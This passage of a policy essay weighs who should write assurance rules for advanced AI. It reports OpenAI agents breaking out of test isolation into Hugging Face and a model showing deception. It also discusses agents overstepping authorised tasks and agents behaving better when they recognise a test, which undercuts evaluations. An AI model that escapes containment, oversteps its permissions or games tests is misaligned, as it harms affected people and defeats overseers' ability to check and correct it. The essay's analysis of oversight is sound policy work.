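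OpenAI had designed the isolation that failed, and Hugging Face couldn't object to a test it didn't know about. METR's investigation was valuable because someone outside the company examined the agents' behaviour and reasoning, but it took place after the break-in and depended on OpenAI's records. The NTSB can demand evidence after an air crash without the manufacturer's consent, but METR has no such power.

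Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post, according to 高. The AI Act already required developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents. If Benifei is right, either the break-in didn't meet the legal definition of a serious incident, which would be a flaw in the rule, or OpenAI failed to follow the rule by telling the public before it told the regulator.

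California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over evidence and may make other companies more careful, but it comes too late to stop the test.

Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, reported that Anthropic's chief executive also called for third-party evaluators and for an exemption from competition law so that companies could coordinate on safety. Evaluators would help with the problem in both of OpenAI's cases if they could see the evidence before a release or a dangerous test. The exemption needs more caution because companies allowed to coordinate on safety rules could agree on weak ones.

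If OpenAI had decided to release GPT-6.1 Astra anyway, California could have fined it for breaking its published framework. OpenAI could have tried to avoid the fine by changing the framework first. The AI Office could have gone further by evaluating the model itself and ordering its withdrawal from the EU, but it would have had to decide for itself how much deception is too much.

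## Who should write assurance requirements for advanced AI?

Before a developer finishes a model, somebody should decide how much deception is too much. There are five serious proposals for who should write such rules: a public regulator with its own laboratory, a recognised standards body, independent experts chosen by a government, private regulators that compete for customers under government licence, and private certifiers whose approval protects a company from some lawsuits. Writing an assurance requirement involves several jobs, and each proposal suits some of them better than others. For instance, a public authority should decide how much risk is acceptable, but people who build the models should help devise the tests.

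### A public regulator with its own laboratory

A regulator answers to elected politicians, and the law can let it demand evidence that a company would rather withhold. If it also has a laboratory, it can check what companies tell it. The FAA's engineers built an affordable fuel tank system after two industry-led groups failed to find one.

In *Regulatory Markets* (2026), Gillian Hadfield, an academic at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, doubt that governments could write assurance requirements for AI. Governments struggle to recruit top engineers, and Hadfield and Clark argue that any that governments did hire would lack the incentives and support to invent new testing technology, which is "just not what the public sector is good at."

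Governments can build technical expertise in testing AI. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, developed Inspect, software for testing and scoring a model's abilities (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024, *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*). A regulator needs enough skilled people to repeat the most important tests and recognise a bad one, but it doesn't have to be more inventive than the industry. Hadfield and Clark concede that their proposal to license private testers would need such people too, because the government would have to judge the testers' work.

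A capable regulator may still serve the government more than the public. China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023, and by 2024 its standards authority had set numerical tests for meeting them. Developers must compile at least 500 questions that a model should refuse to answer and at least 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first group and no more than 5% of the second. Few Western rules are as concrete. But the law behind these tests also requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values", so a model may fail for being too frank about politics. Western governments also have their own interests, as the weak export ciphers showed.

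### Recognised standards bodies

Standards bodies already have settled procedures, members in many countries, and links to certification and trade rules. For *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 people who write AI standards, use them or work on alternatives, focusing on fairness in language models. The interviewees generally respected the big international bodies, whose joint AI committee has 45 participating countries and 25 observers. A company that sells in 30 countries would rather meet one shared standard than a different one in each country.

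ISO standards take 18 to 36 months to write, and a developer may release several models in that time. One interviewee said that large technology companies pay people to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggle to find five. Another thought a newcomer would need more than 18 months to feel comfortable taking part. Attempts to include more people have sometimes slowed the work further, because members who could attend only some meetings reopened questions the committee had nearly settled.

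Hadfield and Clark think more open committees wouldn't solve the problem. In the nineteenth century, a private institute could properly write the standards that stopped steamboat boilers from exploding, because everyone agreed on that goal. People don't agree on what makes a hiring program fair. Laws also differ between countries. Under the American four-fifths rule, a hiring process may be discriminatory if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the most successful group's. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that a system built to a standard based on this rule would be illegal in Britain.

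Roberts and Ziosi would therefore have standards bodies write only general procedures for well-understood problems and leave new tests to faster organisations, such as public AI institutes and industry groups. This is sensible, but general procedures can be very weak. In *Going pro?*, a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute (a British research body) and an American partner, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 people who check AI systems or know the field well. One auditor said a company could meet some criteria in ISO/IEC 42001 by doing either very little or an enormous amount.

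### Independent experts appointed by government

Paskov and colleagues wanted the EU to set up a taskforce of independent researchers to write standards for testing general-purpose AI (GPAI). The taskforce would update the standards about once a year, or sooner after an alert, and would vet outside testers and audit their results. In their view, a good test gives a true result in the laboratory, predicts how the model will behave in real use, and gives the same result when repeated. Other organisations should also be able to run it without rebuilding it.

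Experts can work quickly, as those who wrote the EU code did, when they don't need everyone's consent. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the EU appointed 60 independent experts to the AI Act's scientific panel, one of two places where Paskov and colleagues had suggested housing their taskforce. The panel's duties include helping to develop ways of testing models.

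Nobody votes for these experts, though, and an official can largely decide the outcome by choosing who sits on a panel. EFSA asked a group made up mostly of one method's supporters to judge that method. It would help to appoint some sceptics, and to let the experts write the test while an accountable official decides what result is good enough. Neither step would solve the practical problems that Paskov and colleagues admit. The taskforce might not pay enough to attract the best people, and it would depend on developers for documents and access to models.

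### Competing private regulators

In Hadfield and Clark's proposal, a government says what result it wants and private companies work out how to achieve it. For example, to address the risk that someone uses a model to make a biological weapon, the government would announce a date by which every developer of the most capable models must hire a licensed testing company. To get a licence, a testing company would have to convince an expert group that its methods give high confidence that a model doesn't make such weapons easier to produce. Developers could choose among the licensed testers and switch between them. The testers would compete on price and efficiency, but one that failed to meet the government's safety goal would lose its licence.

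A compulsory market for testing could bring in a lot of money. Investors put billions into making AI more powerful and very little into checking it, and this market would give some of them a reason to pay for better tests. Where there are many AI companies, the government would supervise perhaps five or ten testers instead of 1,000 companies. A tester licensed in several countries could also spare developers a separate process in each, while each country would still decide which testers to trust.

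The weakness is that the testers' customers are the companies they test. The problem is worse because very few companies develop the most capable models. If six developers split their business equally among three testers, each tester has two customers and loses half its income when one leaves, so it has a strong reason not to fail either of them. Hadfield and Clark themselves cite as warnings the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and the FAA's oversight of Boeing.

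They reply that a government can revoke licences and limit any tester's share of the market, and that rival testers will have a reason to expose cheats. This should work where the government can measure the outcome. For example, it can count accidents involving self-driving cars and see which tester approved them. But if nobody makes a biological weapon with AI next year, that won't show that any of the tests worked, so the government would have to judge the tests rather than the outcome. For the rarest and worst risks, the expert group that grants the licences would in effect be writing the requirement.

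### Private certification in exchange for legal protection

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, borrows much from Hadfield and Clark but makes the system voluntary. A government commission licenses several private bodies. A developer can ask one of them to certify that it meets the body's safety and security standards, and the body then audits the developer once a year. In return, people harmed when a customer misuses the developer's model can't sue the developer for damages. Ball compares developers to phone companies, which fraud victims can't sue, and expects AI to become as basic to everyday life as the phone.

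Ball argues that without such a system, judges and juries with no expertise in AI would set the standards one lawsuit at a time, in whatever order cases arrived. Lawsuits are also an expensive way to help victims, who receive only about half the money awarded in American cases of this kind. A legislature that would never make testing compulsory might also accept a voluntary bargain.

Companies might pick the most lenient certifier. To discourage this, the commission could revoke a negligent certifier's licence, and all of its customers would lose their legal protection at once. A careful company would then have a reason to avoid a lax certifier. But if one certifier had approved half the industry, officials might hesitate to punish so many companies for the certifier's failure. The public would also have given up its right to sue before anyone knew whether certification worked.

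Ball's protection wouldn't cover a company that had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It also wouldn't cover harm from a company's own use of its model, so it wouldn't have shielded OpenAI from damages claims over the break-in at Hugging Face. Ball suggests weaker versions too, including one in which a court would presume that a certified company had taken reasonable care unless a victim proved otherwise. That version is better for the public because a lawsuit could still force a company to disclose hidden evidence.

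In August 2026 California's legislature passed a related bill, SB 813, which would require the state to certify independent testing organisations by January 2028. Telecompaper's *Californian law-makers back voluntary AI safety framework with third-party checks* reported that the non-profit Fathom sponsored the bill, which would go to the governor for approval. Ball was a fellow at Fathom when he wrote his paper and has since joined OpenAI, according to the contributor list of *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's AI law. Private regulators would test Clark's company, Anthropic, among others. These ties don't make their arguments wrong, but both proposals let developers choose and pay their own inspectors, which is convenient for developers.

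Groves and colleagues call a check *second-party* if the checker has a contract with the company and *third-party* if it doesn't. People often describe either kind as independent. Both private proposals rely on second-party checks by this definition. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside checks could do more to protect AI companies than to protect people.

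### Splitting the job

The people Groves and colleagues interviewed wanted common standards but couldn't agree on who should set them, and several suggested their own organisations. This question is easier to answer if different people do different parts of the work.

| Job | Who should hold the pen | Earlier case that supports this |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the tolerated risk | Legislators, or a regulator that answers to them | The Commission could reject ISO/IEC 42001 because the AI Act had already said whose risks counted |
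| Devising the test | Independent experts, with advice from developers' engineers | An outsider could have asked for the test that made the 787's battery fail |
| Setting the pass mark | The regulator, with published reasons | The FAA's laboratory work supported a 12% oxygen limit instead of the military's 9% |
| Running the test | The developer, with a public laboratory repeating the most important parts | Boeing relied on a single supplier's test of an ungrounded battery |
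| Revising the rule | The regulator, on fixed dates and after serious incidents | The FAA received better guidance on safety analysis in 2002 and still hadn't issued it in 2014 |

The tolerated risk is how much harm the public will accept, and the pass mark is the test result that shows a system stays within that limit. If a company sets the pass mark, it will be tempted to set it at a score its current model already reaches.

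Legislators should usually let others design the test. New York City's law on hiring software requires an independent audit that compares how often the software selects people from different groups. It doesn't require the auditor to check whether the software is accurate, an omission one interviewee complained about to Groves and colleagues. A program that picked applicants at random would select people from each group at similar rates, so it should do well in the audit, even though it would be useless to employers and unfair to the best applicants.

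Developers' engineers should be able to propose hazards and tests, because they have often seen a model fail in ways nobody else has, but they shouldn't have a veto. Standards bodies would become useful later, once a test had worked for a few years and companies in many countries wanted the same version.

### One requirement worked through

Suppose an AI agent is required to stay within its authorised tasks. If an employee asks it to book a flight, it should do so without reading her private messages or charging a colleague's card.

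The regulator decides that the agent may overstep in at most 1 task in 10,000. If each run fails with probability *p*, and failures are independent, the chance of *n* runs in a row without a failure is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The tester wants an agent whose failure rate equals the limit, *p*, to have no more than a 5% chance of completing all *n* runs without failing. This takes about 3/*p* runs, so a limit of 1 in 10,000 requires about 30,000 runs without a failure. If an agent completes *n* runs without failing, the tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

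Good agents can fail this test. An agent that oversteps once in 100,000 tasks is ten times better than required, but it still has a 26% chance of overstepping at least once in 30,000 runs. The regulator can allow one or two failures if the developer pays for more runs. In all three versions of the test in the table, an agent whose failure rate is right at the limit has only a 5% chance of passing.

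| Failures allowed | Runs needed | Chance that an agent ten times better than the limit passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 74% |
| 1 | 47,000 | 92% |
| 2 | 63,000 | 97% |

The tester has to choose a version before starting and report every attempt. If a company could keep retaking the test, an agent at the limit would have a more than 50% chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts.

Several of these choices are about values. No experiment can show that 1 in 10,000 is acceptable. If customers gave the agent a million tasks a day, it would overstep about 100 times a day. That might be tolerable if it opened the wrong file, but not if it emptied bank accounts. Someone also has to decide what counts as overstepping, whether a trivial case counts as much as a serious one, and whether 95% confidence is enough. (For 99%, the developer would need about 46,000 clean runs.)

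Other decisions require engineering judgment, such as how to detect an overstep and whether the runs are independent. Suppose the 30,000 runs consist of 300 tasks, each in 100 slightly different wordings. If the agent always behaves the same way on a given task, the tester has only 300 independent results, which support a limit of 1 in 100. But Paskov and colleagues cite research in which rephrasing the questions substantially changed the results. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to measure.

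Choosing which tasks to test an AI agent on involves both values and engineering. An engineer can find out what customers mostly use the agent for, but the regulator may want extra tests of rare tasks that could hurt people badly. A developer that controlled this choice could make its agent look much safer without reporting any false results.

All of this assumes that the agent behaves the same way in tests as it does at work. If it behaves better when it recognises a test, the clean runs in which it does so aren't evidence of its ordinary behaviour. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests by detecting them and cutting emissions, until researchers measured the cars on the road. If an agent recognises nine tests out of ten, only 3,000 of the 30,000 clean runs are evidence of its ordinary behaviour. Those runs support a limit of 1 in 1,000, and the tester can't tell which ones they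 are. If the agent recognises every test, more runs won't help.

The regulator would then have to ask for other kinds of evidence. Testers could disguise their tests as ordinary work, check records of real use or study the model's internal workings. The developer could also restrict what the agent can do. An agent without the colleague's card number will be much less able to spend her money, whether or not it thinks someone is watching. These restrictions also need testing, since the isolation around OpenAI's agents failed in July. For the most dangerous uses, the regulator should not accept good behaviour in tests as sufficient evidence.

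### Safeguards and what they cost

Publishing the interests of the people who write the requirements is easy, but stricter rules have larger drawbacks. Paskov and colleagues warn that transparency and conflict-of-interest requirements can slow a group down and make it harder to get information from experts. Ball considers making certifiers' staff sell their shares in AI companies and keeping people who recently worked in the industry off certifiers' boards. But the field is small and people move between employers. By the time *Trust but Verify* appeared, one of its writers had joined Anthropic and another a California state agency. A reasonable compromise would be to publish everyone's interests, publish minutes that record the arguments without naming the speakers, and bar people with a financial stake from setting the pass mark but not from other work.

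Companies could pay into a fund that an independent committee spends, and the research on mobile phones suggests the committee should also choose the research questions. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI provided it free, and the model METR used came from the same family as those in the attack, according to Stan. An investigator shouldn't have to rely on the generosity of the company it is investigating, though the free access doesn't discredit METR's findings, which embarrassed OpenAI. Companies might give less once they lose control of the money, so the payments would have to be compulsory. The committee would also add paperwork and some delay.

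Ten full-time public-interest experts at €150,000 each would cost €1.5 million a year, slightly more than the EU's average grant for representing consumers in all kinds of standards work. Short contracts would waste much of that money if newcomers need 18 months to learn the procedures. They could also make the experts too agreeable if the officials they are supposed to challenge decide whether to renew their contracts.

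**Independent access to models.** Testers need more than the public version of a model. Paskov and colleagues want them to be able to retrain the model, examine its inner workings and try a version without its safety features, which can hide what it is capable of. They point out that Meta tested whether its Llama 3 model would comply with harmful requests, but didn't test what would happen after someone removed the safeguards, which is cheap to do. The main drawback of giving testers this access is that trade secrets could leak. Testers could work in secure rooms on the developer's premises, under legal duties of confidentiality, though this would make their work slower and less convenient. If a government could adopt only one of these measures, it should choose access, because disclosure rules and generous funding achieve little if nobody outside the company can examine the model.

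A regulator can set a deadline after which it writes the rule itself. The FAA gave its first fuel tank group such a deadline, yet took another ten years to require protection for planes already in service. A deadline works only if the regulator is ready to act when it passes. That means paying officials to prepare a draft they may never use, which the European Commission hadn't done for its common specifications on AI. A regulator in a hurry may also write a bad rule, so a rule made this way should expire after a year or two unless the regulator renews it.

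Whoever reviews an incident should be separate from whoever approved the system, as the NTSB was when it investigated the 787, and should have the power to demand records. Companies may report less if they expect every report to become public, so the law could let them report near misses in confidence while requiring them to disclose serious harm. A dramatic incident can also push politicians to write detailed technical rules in a hurry, which Hadfield and Clark list among the risks to their own proposal.

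### Where aviation and telecom are poor guides

Very few people outside a handful of companies have trained one of the most capable AI models, so a regulator will find fewer well-informed people to contradict the developers than it would in aviation. Two companies make most of the world's large airliners, but an aviation committee can also include airlines, pilots' unions and suppliers, who know the aircraft well and want different things from the manufacturers.

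AI developers can sell their models without a common standard, unlike phone companies, which needed one to sell a working phone. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said this was partly why OpenAI and several other developers were largely absent from the standards committees. If regulators wait for these companies to agree on a safety standard voluntarily, it may take a long time.

AI models also change more often than aircraft designs, which can stay in service for decades. Ball reports that developers adjust their models almost weekly. Repeating the 30,000-run test every week would take more than 1.5 million runs a year. The regulator could ask for the full test only after a major change, but it would then have to define "major". Aviation's rules for changed designs made it easier to overlook the 737 MAX's sensors, which hadn't changed. Ball would rather regulate the company, including its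 research practices and the models it uses internally, than approve each model separately. That makes sense for routine safety procedures, but a well-run company can still produce a dangerous model, so the most capable models need their own tests.

The lack of accident data is harder to deal with. The FAA and the manufacturers had decades of records, so they could argue over how often fuel tanks exploded. AI has few comparable records, and an old model's record may reveal little about the next one. *Trust but Verify* points out that governments may lock in rules that don't work if they act early, but leave people exposed if they wait. It recommends using laws such as California's SB 53 to collect more evidence. The need for evidence is a good reason to require incident reports now, but regulators can't wait for reports of disasters that should never happen.

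Regulators grounded every 787 after two battery failures, before anyone died. AI regulators might not have time to intervene, because a flaw in a model is present in every copy and thousands of copies could act on it within the same hour. But if the test environment stays isolated, testers can run an agent 30,000 times without endangering anyone, which nobody could do with a new airliner. AI regulators should therefore rely more on repeated testing than aviation regulators do, and less on the accident record.
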